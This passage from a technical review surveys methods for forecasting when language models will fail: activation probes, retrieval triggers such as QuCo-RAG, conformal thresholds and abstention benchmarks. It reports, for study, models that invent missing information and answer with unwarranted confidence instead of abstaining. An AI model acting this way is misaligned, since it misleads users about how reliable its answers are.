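The difference between the two models was much clearer on larger sets. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's activations added 24.9 points of accuracy and Qwen's added 4.4. A Qwen model larger than Llama gained only 5.8, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's post-training, in which its developers taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Most of Llama's gain remained when he left out the questions it refused. If he is right, developers could train models to make their failures easier to forecast, but nobody has yet compared two versions of one model that differ only in this training.

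### Recognizing an unfamiliar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a model represents unfamiliarity itself, and not only topic or length, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation vector into a few components from a large dictionary. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

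One component was active mostly on unknown entities of all four types, and another mostly on known ones. The first responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the second to the correct names. Because the same component works for both athletes and songs, it can't simply be detecting a topic. (The researchers left out entities about which the model got just one fact right, which made the two groups easier to separate.)

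These components also affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refuse nearly every question in a test about unknown entities, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that component's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

However, a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separated errors that depend strongly on the subject, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, from errors that hardly depend on it, such as saying that an obscure person was born in Portland. For a Llama model, detectors that use internal signals distinguished the second kind of error from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the first kind with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69.

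Encouragingly, 94% of the answers about the least-read subjects were errors of the detectable kind. But when nearly every answer is wrong, a detector can catch the errors just by flagging obscure subjects. The overall AUROC doesn't show whether a detector could find the 5% of answers that were right.

A single mention in the training data may be enough to leave a trace. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and trained probes on a question together with a proposed answer. These probes check answers instead of forecasting them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe gave correct answers an average probability of 84% when the entity appeared once in the corpus, and 82% when it appeared often. The model itself chose the right option only 54% of the time for entities seen once. On events after the model's release, the probe's average fell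 to between 61% and 64%, and for the 32-billion-parameter version it was 51%, close to a coin flip. (The average covers only correct answers, so a probe that called too many answers correct would also score well.)

Many easy tasks in rare domains, such as nearly solved 15-puzzles and ciphers with a shift of 12, contain no unfamiliar names. A component that responds to unknown entities would probably miss them. None of these studies tested whether a probe trained on common tasks would do better.

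### Moving a probe to another domain

Kazei also trained probes on one set of factual questions and tested them on two others without adjustment. He measured how much more accurate each probe was than a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Llama's probes kept 81% of this advantage on the new sets. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than the baseline on average, although Gemma's had done well on the sets they were trained on.

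Some of these failures may come from the scale of a probe's forecasts rather than their ranking, because accuracy depends on the cutoff between predicted success and predicted failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured only ranking, which may be one reason their probes seemed to transfer better.

The error in scale can be large. Take the models that correctly answered 79% of questions about US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Suppose a probe trained on the US questions gives an Ethiopian question a 90% chance of success. If right answers have the same spread of scores in both domains, and so do wrong ones, the odds need to be multiplied by

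(0.12 / 0.88) / (0.79 / 0.21) = 0.036

The odds drop from 9 to 0.33, so the forecast drops from 90% to 25%. As with an assessor, this correction requires some graded answers from the new domain.

Ranking can also get worse. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes on programming problems in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on different problems in the same language or another. They also measured confidence as the probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether its finished program was correct. The AUROCs were:

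| Model and method | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe before writing | 0.891 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, confidence afterwards | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe before writing | 0.720 | 0.669 |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence afterwards | 0.696 | 0.691 |

On a programming language they weren't trained on, the probes did no better than the model's confidence, which needs no training examples. The probes can still save the compute of writing a program that is likely to fail. All three languages tested are common, and the problems were all of the same kind, so a probe might do even worse on a rare language such as Befunge-98.

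### Who can use a probe

Most leading developers don't release their models' weights, so outsiders can't build probes for those models. The developers can, and Campos and colleagues note that probes already serve as first-stage monitors in deployed systems. Published tests of success forecasts mostly use open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The tests described here use only text, so they don't show whether a probe could forecast the visual errors that dominate Humanity's First Exam.

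A probe also works for only one model, since the numbers in another model's vectors mean different things. A new version of the model needs a new probe, trained on that version's vectors and marked answers. Changing the reasoning effort also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so a probe trained at low effort may forecast poorly at high effort.

Retraining a probe can take few graded answers when failures are common. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results with as few as 160 trivia questions, and about 2,560 matched the results from the full set of nearly 50,000. But they deliberately chose question sets on which the models had middling accuracy. If half of those 160 answers were wrong, the probe had 80 failures to learn from. For a model that fails 3% of easy tasks, someone would have to grade about 2,700 answers to find that many.

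## Using retrieval to detect and repair unfamiliarity

A probe can reveal that a model probably lacks a fact, and retrieval can then supply it. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. But searching takes time and money, and a bad document can lead the model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right. Many systems therefore use adaptive retrieval, which means deciding for each question or sentence whether to search. When a system searches only if the model is likely to be wrong without it, the decision to search is also a prediction of failure.

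### A popularity threshold

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested an early rule of this kind. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Under their rule, the system searches when popularity is below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of relation.

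They compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 with and without a retrieved passage:

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Searching changed 17% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. When it introduced an error, the retrieved passage contained the correct answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% over all questions. With the best version of the popularity rule, 46.5% of answers were correct, 5.3 percentage points more than with the best method that treated all questions alike.

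The table also shows that deciding to search differs from forecasting failure, because on 49% of the questions a forecast of failure would be correct but searching wouldn't help. Mallen and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the most correct final answers, so each threshold marks where searching starts to improve accuracy, which may not be where failure becomes likely. Popularity was only moderately informative as a forecast. Its logarithm correlated with correctness at about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for a small model. On questions about which country something is in, accuracy hardly depended on popularity, because models could often guess the country from the name.

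### Searching when the model seems unsure

The popularity rule determines whether to search only once, before the answer begins, but a long answer may need several facts that the question doesn't mention. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which repeats the decision for each sentence. The model drafts its next sentence, and FLARE keeps the draft if every token's probability was above a threshold. Otherwise, FLARE runs a search and has the model write the sentence again.

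An error in the draft can also cause the search to return the wrong documents. If the model has written that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, searching for that sentence may return documents about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question, such as which university Biden attended.

A low probability can also mean that the model was choosing between two equally good wordings. DRAGIN, which Su, Tang and colleagues (2024) presented in *DRAGIN*, tries to ignore such cases by giving each token the score

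H × a × s

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for that token and a is the largest attention weight that any later token gives it, a measure of how much the network draws on it. The last factor, s, is 0 for words such as "the" and 1 for all others. Suppose two tokens both have an entropy of 2. If the first has an attention weight of 0.3 and the second 0.01, they score 0.6 and 0.02, and only the first is likely to trigger a search.

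FLARE and DRAGIN both rely on the model being unsure when it lacks a fact. Jiang and colleagues cited earlier evidence that large models are well calibrated, but both methods may miss an error that a model makes on every run. Developers can also train a model to ask for a search. The model in *When to Retrieve* (2024) learned to request searches more often for unpopular subjects, although it was never given data on their popularity.

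### Checking claims against the training data

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses corpus counts instead of the model's uncertainty to decide when to retrieve. In the paper's example of how uncertainty can mislead, a model named the wrong film director, Mario Camerini. DRAGIN, an uncertainty-based method, gave the name a low uncertainty score but gave a high one to "II", which the model had copied from the question.

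QuCo-RAG applies two tests. Before the model answers, a program extracts the m entities in the question and counts how often each occurs in the pretraining corpus. QuCo-RAG searches if

(1/m) Σ freq(eᵢ) < 1,000

After each sentence, a small language model extracts the factual claims as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (film, directed by, person). QuCo-RAG then counts the passages of about 1,000 tokens that contain both entities:

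cooc(h, t) = number of passages containing both h and t

If this count is zero for any claim in the sentence, QuCo-RAG searches for that claim's head entity and relation, then has the model rewrite the sentence. The query leaves out the tail entity because it may be wrong.

One of the test questions asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare in the corpus, so QuCo-RAG searched at the start, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director. It then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. The two names never occurred together in the corpus, so QuCo-RAG searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrected the name to Małgorzata Braunek. With DRAGIN, the model wrongly named Igor Maslennikov as the director, with low uncertainty. DRAGIN reacted only to the first name the model invented for his mother, and then searched for Maslennikov's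 mother.

The first test averages the number of occurrences across the entities in a question, so one common entity can hide a rare one. If a question mentions a film with 20 occurrences and a country with 200 million, the average is about 100 million. This mattered little in practice, since using the rarest entity instead changed accuracy by less than half a point. The second test can still catch errors the first one misses.

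Min and colleagues used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. These are the percentages for QuCo-RAG and the best of the other methods they tried:

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, best other method | 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best other method | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
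| OLMo-2-13B | 29.7 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

The OLMo-2 models have a public corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, and QuCo-RAG gained 5 to 12 points on them. For the other four models, whose training data is secret, it used the OLMo-2 corpus as a proxy and gained about 3 to 14 points. Min and colleagues think the proxy works because large web corpora overlap so much. (Most of the triggers that use a model's internal signals can't run on the GPT models, so QuCo-RAG had fewer competitors there.)

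QuCo-RAG also worked in a specialized domain. On biomedical research questions, using counts from the same general corpus, it raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 55.2% to 66.4% with about one search per question. FLARE reached 63.4% but searched three times as often, probably because the model assigns medical terms low probabilities even when it uses them correctly. DRAGIN searched 1.7 times per question and did not improve accuracy.

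### Better answers from poor forecasts

These gains don't show that corpus counts forecast failure well. On one set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a small Llama model answered 17.6% correctly without searching and 31.2% when it always searched. If a coin flip decided whether it searched, its expected accuracy would be 24.4%, almost 7 points higher than without searching, even though a coin flip has an AUROC of 0.5 as a forecast of failure.

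Those two percentages come from Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), who compared 35 adaptive methods in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* They measured the accuracy of the final answers and, separately, how well each method predicted whether the model would be right without searching. The results for DRAGIN and for mean entropy, which is simply the average entropy of the answer's tokens, were very different:

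| Method | TriviaQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, AUROC | 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy | 2WikiMultihopQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search once | 61.0% | – | 37.4% | – |
| Mean entropy | 65.0% | 0.72 | 37.8% | 0.68 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 0.52 | 45.6% | 0.46 |

DRAGIN gave the most accurate answers on both sets but predicted failure no better than chance. Across all six sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for mean entropy. Its accuracy is partly due to searching two or three times per question, which helps when an answer combines several facts. Its scores predict failure poorly partly because they are designed to pick when to search within an answer, rather than to rank whole questions.

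When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tuned a method on one set of questions and tested it on another, its forecasts also often lost more accuracy than its final answers. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, and forecast accuracy never improved. The methods tended to search more, which can keep the answers good while the forecasts get worse.

Rules based on popularity can also hide poor decisions about when to search. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide when to search using only features of the question. The resulting answers were about as accurate as those from methods based on the model's uncertainty, but the popularity classifier searched for 84% to 100% of the questions on five of the six datasets. It was selective only on TriviaQA, where it searched for 15% of the questions and got 63.2% right, slightly less than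 the 63.6% from never searching. Perfect decisions about when to search would have given 73.6%.

QuCo-RAG's frequency test has a similar weakness. Min and colleagues report how OLMo-2-7B did without searching at each level of entity frequency. These figures imply that the threshold of 1,000 flags 77% of the questions the model got wrong and 69% of those it got right. The threshold therefore has an AUROC of 0.54 as a yes-or-no forecast. Ranking the questions by frequency raises the AUROC to about 0.60, the same as Zhang and colleagues found for counts of short runs of tokens.

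The frequency test on its own still scored higher than always searching, with 27.6% correct answers against 23.7%, but the same breakdown suggests that its choice of which questions to search on wasn't the reason. Always searching also beat never searching on the questions above the threshold, so combining the always-search results below the threshold with the no-search results above it gives only 22.4%. Something else, perhaps the prompt, must account for the difference.

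### Two names together don't make a claim true

The second test contributed more to QuCo-RAG's gain. Removing it lowered accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA by 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 for removing the frequency test. The second test can show that a claim lacks support in the corpus, but it can't confirm that a claim is true. If a film and a person never appear in the same passage, the corpus doesn't support the claim that the person directed the film. If they do appear together, the person could be the director, the producer or a critic.

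In an appendix, Min and colleagues measured how many errors the co-occurrence test misses. They took 200 wrong answers each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The test had flagged 52% of the false sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2WikiMultihopQA. In about 60–70% of the false sentences it missed, the two entities did occur together, but the sentence misstated their relation.

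An extended version of QuCo-RAG also searches when a claim's head, relation and tail never occur in the corpus as one continuous phrase, even if the two entities occur together. This raised detection to 81% and 77% and final accuracy by a little over 2 points, but increased the number of searches by 39% and 51%.

The analysis covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the tests flag correct ones. Without that false-alarm rate, the detection rate means little, because a test that flagged every sentence would detect all the errors. The phrase check probably flags many true claims, because a corpus can state a fact many times without using those exact words in that order. The co-occurrence test also gives false alarms when the corpus uses another name, such as "NYC" for New York City, or predates the event. Min and colleagues accept false alarms because an unnecessary search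 does little harm, but a user who received a warning each time might find them less acceptable.

### What the search results reveal

Once a system has searched, the results give it new evidence about whether the answer will be right. One might expect trouble if the best match is poor or the documents have little in common. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested several such signals on 3,610 real search queries answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They gave the model the top two documents from each of three search methods and measured the rank correlation between each signal and the quality of the answer:

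| Signal | Correlation with answer quality |
|---|---|
| Score of the best match | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Spread of the scores | −0.13 to 0.12 |
| Closeness in meaning of the question and the documents | 0.19 to 0.30 |

All of these signals are weak. A document can match a question closely and still be useless to the model. Asked who won the most NBA MVP awards, the model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" from memory, but it got the question wrong after reading a retrieved passage about a player who had won six, which didn't name him. Combining signals about the search, the documents' quality and the model's own uncertainty gave better predictions than any one kind alone.

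*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) takes another approach, training a small network to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular model. The network learns from records of whether the model answered correctly after reading similar passages, so, like an assessor, it needs graded answers.

A more direct check is whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if someone could give a definite, plausible answer from them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Documents are also insufficient if they contradict each other and give no way to decide between them. Google's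 Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples, without seeing the correct answers.

The strongest models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, mostly because they already knew the answer. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence in a logistic regression. For Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, this raised accuracy on the questions it was surest about by more than 10 points over using confidence alone. On a harder set, where Gemma answered only 18.4% correctly, adding the label brought no improvement.

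Searching can also make a model less likely to decline a question, which removes a useful warning. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them. With documents, these shares dropped to 52% and 18.6%, and many of the new answers were wrong. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

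A model may give a wrong answer based on documents that are related to the question but don't answer it. This is a particular danger in rare domains, where a search may find nothing closer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that was asked how much money a company called Green Fields raised in December 2018. The documents covered the company's activities in 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

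A false document is harder to detect than a missing one. A passage that clearly states the wrong birthplace meets the definition of sufficiency, so it would pass the check. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created such passages by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and found that instructing small models to abstain didn't protect them. Common facts usually appear in several documents that can contradict a false one, but a rare fact may appear in only one document.

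A system can also compare the model's answers with and without the documents. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) uses this comparison to sort errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, it probably ignored the documents. If its answer with the documents is wrong but appears in them, they misled it. Disagreement between the two answers is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. When only one of GPT-3's two answers to a PopQA question was right, the right one was the answer from memory more than a third of the time.

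### Why facts are easier to retrieve than skills

To use a retrieved birthplace, a model only has to find a word in a passage and repeat it, which training on many texts teaches it to do. Small models can still fail at this. When Gu and colleagues gave their 1.9-billion-parameter model a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on search queries rose from 19.6% to 46.8%, and it still did better on answers that were common in its training data.

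A skill is different because the model has to apply it at every step. Reading a programming language's manual doesn't change the model's weights, so habits it learned from other languages still influence each token it writes. The models in EsoLang-Bench had the documentation and still failed most of the problems. In Musawi and Lu's cipher test, GPT-4o wrote correct tables of letter replacements but misapplied them, so it already had all the information a search could have given it.

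Joren and colleagues found a milder version of this with ordinary facts. The model sometimes gave incorrect answers even when the documents contained enough information, because it failed to combine the facts or got the arithmetic wrong.

Search results are also a poor way to detect that a model lacks a skill. A request for a Befunge-98 program would probably bring up the manual, which matches the request closely and contains every rule the model needs. The measures above would then show no problem, even if the model couldn't write the program. For a question about steaming mugs in a photograph, there is nothing to look up.

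Retrieval can help with an unfamiliar format if it finds something the model can reuse instead of something it has to learn. In the workspace experiments by Sharma and colleagues, for example, a library of ready-made code helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Brainfuck, although written advice had not.

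## Deciding when to answer, check, abstain or warn

A 10% risk of error may be acceptable in a film recommendation but far too high in a drug dose. To act on a forecast, an assistant or its user also has to weigh the harm an error would do against the downsides of avoiding it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, E the cost of an error that nobody notices, and C the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is pE. With a check that always finds the error, the loss is C. Checking, or warning the user to check, therefore pays when

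p × E > C, or equivalently p > C/E

If a check takes one minute and an unnoticed error wastes twenty, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Real checks miss some errors. A check that finds an error with probability d prevents only that share of the expected loss, so the threshold rises to C/(dE). A user who knows little about a domain might catch one error in four, which raises the threshold from 5% to 20%. Such a user may do better to ask someone who knows the domain. Lin and colleagues argue similarly that the decision to step in during an agent's run should depend, at each step, on whether doing so would change the outcome as well as on how likely the run is to fail.

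For agents, good forecasts for single steps also aren't enough to forecast the whole run, because the result depends on how often failures occur together. Suppose each of ten steps has a 5% chance of failure, and any failure ruins the run. The run succeeds 60% of the time if failures are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if no two ever occur in the same run.

The rule for abstaining is similar. Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer is correct with probability q, its expected score is q − L(1 − q), which is above 0 when

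q > L/(1 + L)

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial retrieval products, uses a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. A penalty of 19 raises the required confidence to 95%, which matches the 5% failure threshold above.

Both rules need calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking.

### What a warning means in a common and a rare domain

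Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and fails 50 of them. A predictor flags 80% of the failures (40 of 50) and 10% of the successes (95 of 950), so only 40 of its 135 warnings, about 30%, are correct. It misses the other 10 failures.

Now suppose the predictor works equally well in a rare domain where half the answers fail:

| | Common domain | Rare domain |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 requests | 50 | 500 |
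| Correct warnings | 40 | 400 |
| False alarms | 95 | 50 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 30% | 89% |
| Failures without a warning | 10 | 100 |
| Share of unmarked answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 18% |
| Minutes lost if the user checks nothing | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Minutes lost if the user checks only marked answers | 335 | 2,450 |
| Minutes lost if the user checks everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

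In the common domain, the warnings save two thirds of the lost time if users keep checking, even though most warnings are false. In the rare domain, nearly all warnings are right, but users should still check every answer, because even answers without a warning have an 18% chance of being wrong.

With these costs and this predictor, checking only the marked answers is the best policy when the domain's failure rate is between about 0.7% and 19%. Below that range, it is better to check nothing, because even marked answers fail too rarely to justify a check, and above it, it is better to check everything, because even unmarked answers fail too often. An assistant therefore needs a rough estimate of the domain's failure rate before it can decide whether to leave an unmarked answer unchecked.

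The predictor in this example is also good, with an AUROC of 0.85 as a yes-or-no forecast. A weaker predictor that caught half the failures and gave a false alarm on 30% of the successes would have an AUROC of 0.6, about as good as the corpus counts described earlier. In the common domain, only 8% of its warnings would be right, and checking them would cut the loss only from 1,000 minutes to 810.

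### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer may prefer to set a limit on errors, such as at most 10% of the answers given, and let the assistant abstain as often as it must. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold for this from graded examples. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a version that works as follows:

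1. Collect graded answers from the kind of requests the assistant will receive, with an uncertainty score for each.
2. Choose the highest tolerable error rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the answers with a score at or below it and how many of them are wrong.
4. Compute an upper limit for the true error rate. This is the highest rate that would still produce so few errors at least 5% of the time. Ten errors in 200 answers give a limit of just over 8%, and 16 errors give about 12%.
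5. Pick the highest threshold whose upper limit is no more than 10%. The assistant answers when its uncertainty is at or below this threshold and abstains otherwise.

The method doesn't require a theory of why the model fails. A poor uncertainty score makes the assistant abstain more often but doesn't break the guarantee. The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same mix as the graded ones.

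Even when they did, the guarantee didn't quite hold. Salem and colleagues tested three small models on school science questions, and the error rate exceeded 10% in 9–11% of trials, when the guarantee allowed at most 5%. They attribute this to having only about 586 graded examples, but the upper limit already accounts for sample size. A more likely explanation is that trying 100 thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The error rates measured on the test questions are also noisy.

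### Why the guarantee can fail in a rare domain

The guarantee covers the average over all answers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers concern common domains and 2% of these are wrong, while 50 concern a rare domain and 60% of these are wrong. That makes 19 + 30 = 49 errors, so the assistant meets a 5% limit while getting most answers in the rare domain wrong. If the rare domain's share then doubles to 10%, the overall error rate rises to 7.8% and exceeds the limit.

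Related conformal methods give a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. They have the same weakness. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such a method can reach 90% by covering all the familiar cases and systematically failing on the unfamiliar ones.

Salem and colleagues measured the effect of a changed mix. When the test questions had a different mix of difficulty levels from the graded ones, a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Their remedy is to set separate thresholds for groups of questions. With an unchanged mix, this had the following effect:

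| Model | Answered, one threshold | Wrong | Answered, thresholds by group | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

The drawback of the extra safety is that Qwen answers barely half as many questions and ends up far below the 10% limit. The groups were also based on difficulty, as measured by the model's own uncertainty, rather than on subject. On a harder test with many subjects, the Qwen and Llama models either abstained on every question or still exceeded the limit in the worst group.

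Small groups are a more basic problem. Even if every graded answer is right, it takes 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 graded examples and judge its questions by a broader group's threshold. A rare domain would then get the threshold set for common subjects, which separate thresholds were meant to prevent. It would be safer to abstain in any domain without enough graded examples.

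An assistant also has to recognize which domain a request belongs to. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier for this, and its guarantee depends on the classifier's probabilities being well calibrated. They may not be well calibrated for a domain missing from the classifier's training data.

### Do models abstain when they should?

An assistant wouldn't need a separate threshold if its model abstained at the right times. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, the model must work out a dog's prednisone dose at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. Other questions contain a false premise or concern something nobody knows. A smaller language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, matching human labels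 88% of the time.

Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. In two models, extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. After this training, the models often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. But the models are now old, and the benchmark doesn't quite measure failure in rare domains, where a question usually has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

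The knowledge benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives 0 for abstaining. A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested, and only one model attempted fewer than 65% of the questions.

How often a model abstains depends on more than its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. An ordinary leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher. When both models were prompted never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%).

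Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model how errors will affect its score, so that it can adjust. They did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which all abstained more when the required confidence was higher. But none abstained enough, and with error penalties of 3 and 9, each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Other tests found almost no adjustment. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on mathematics, medical and science questions with penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers, and abstention stayed near zero. Wang, Zhou and colleagues got similar results with penalties from 0.1 to 100 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026).

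Wang and colleagues also tried deciding for the model whether to answer, by asking for its confidence and applying the L/(1 + L) rule themselves. On the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but none reached the 0 they would have scored by always abstaining, because their confidence was much too high.

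The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the required confidence does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model's decision to abstain depends on how likely it is to be correct.

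In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), both a model's confidence and the required confidence level affected whether it answered, but it abstained more readily than the rule prescribes. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a required level of about 67%.

Moon also applied a threshold outside the model, using the probability that the model gave to its own answer being true, recalibrated on graded answers:

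| Required confidence | Answered, model decides | Right | Answered, external threshold | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold changes with the stakes, but the models answer almost the same share of questions regardless. The threshold is most clearly better at 50%, where the models decline many questions they would probably get right.

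But these graded answers came from the same sets of questions as the test. When Moon calibrated the threshold on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the threshold did worse than always abstaining at a required confidence of 75%, because fewer than 75% of the answers it let through were right. A threshold calibrated on PopQA was too cautious on trivia. An assistant that moves from common subjects to rare ones is therefore likely to answer when it should abstain, which is the more harmful of the two mistakes.

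Training the model to make the decision also had problems. After Moon trained one of the models to follow stated thresholds, the model answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt, it answered over 93%.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

All these thresholds depend on an estimate of how often the model fails, and a small test can miss rare failures. If 300 random requests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests with no failures.

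*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a bad output, which gives more information than recording whether one output was bad. It then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has a p of 1% and the tenth riskiest has a p of 0.1%. So about one prompt in 1,000 reaches 1%, and one in 100 reaches 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase:

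| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest | p for the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

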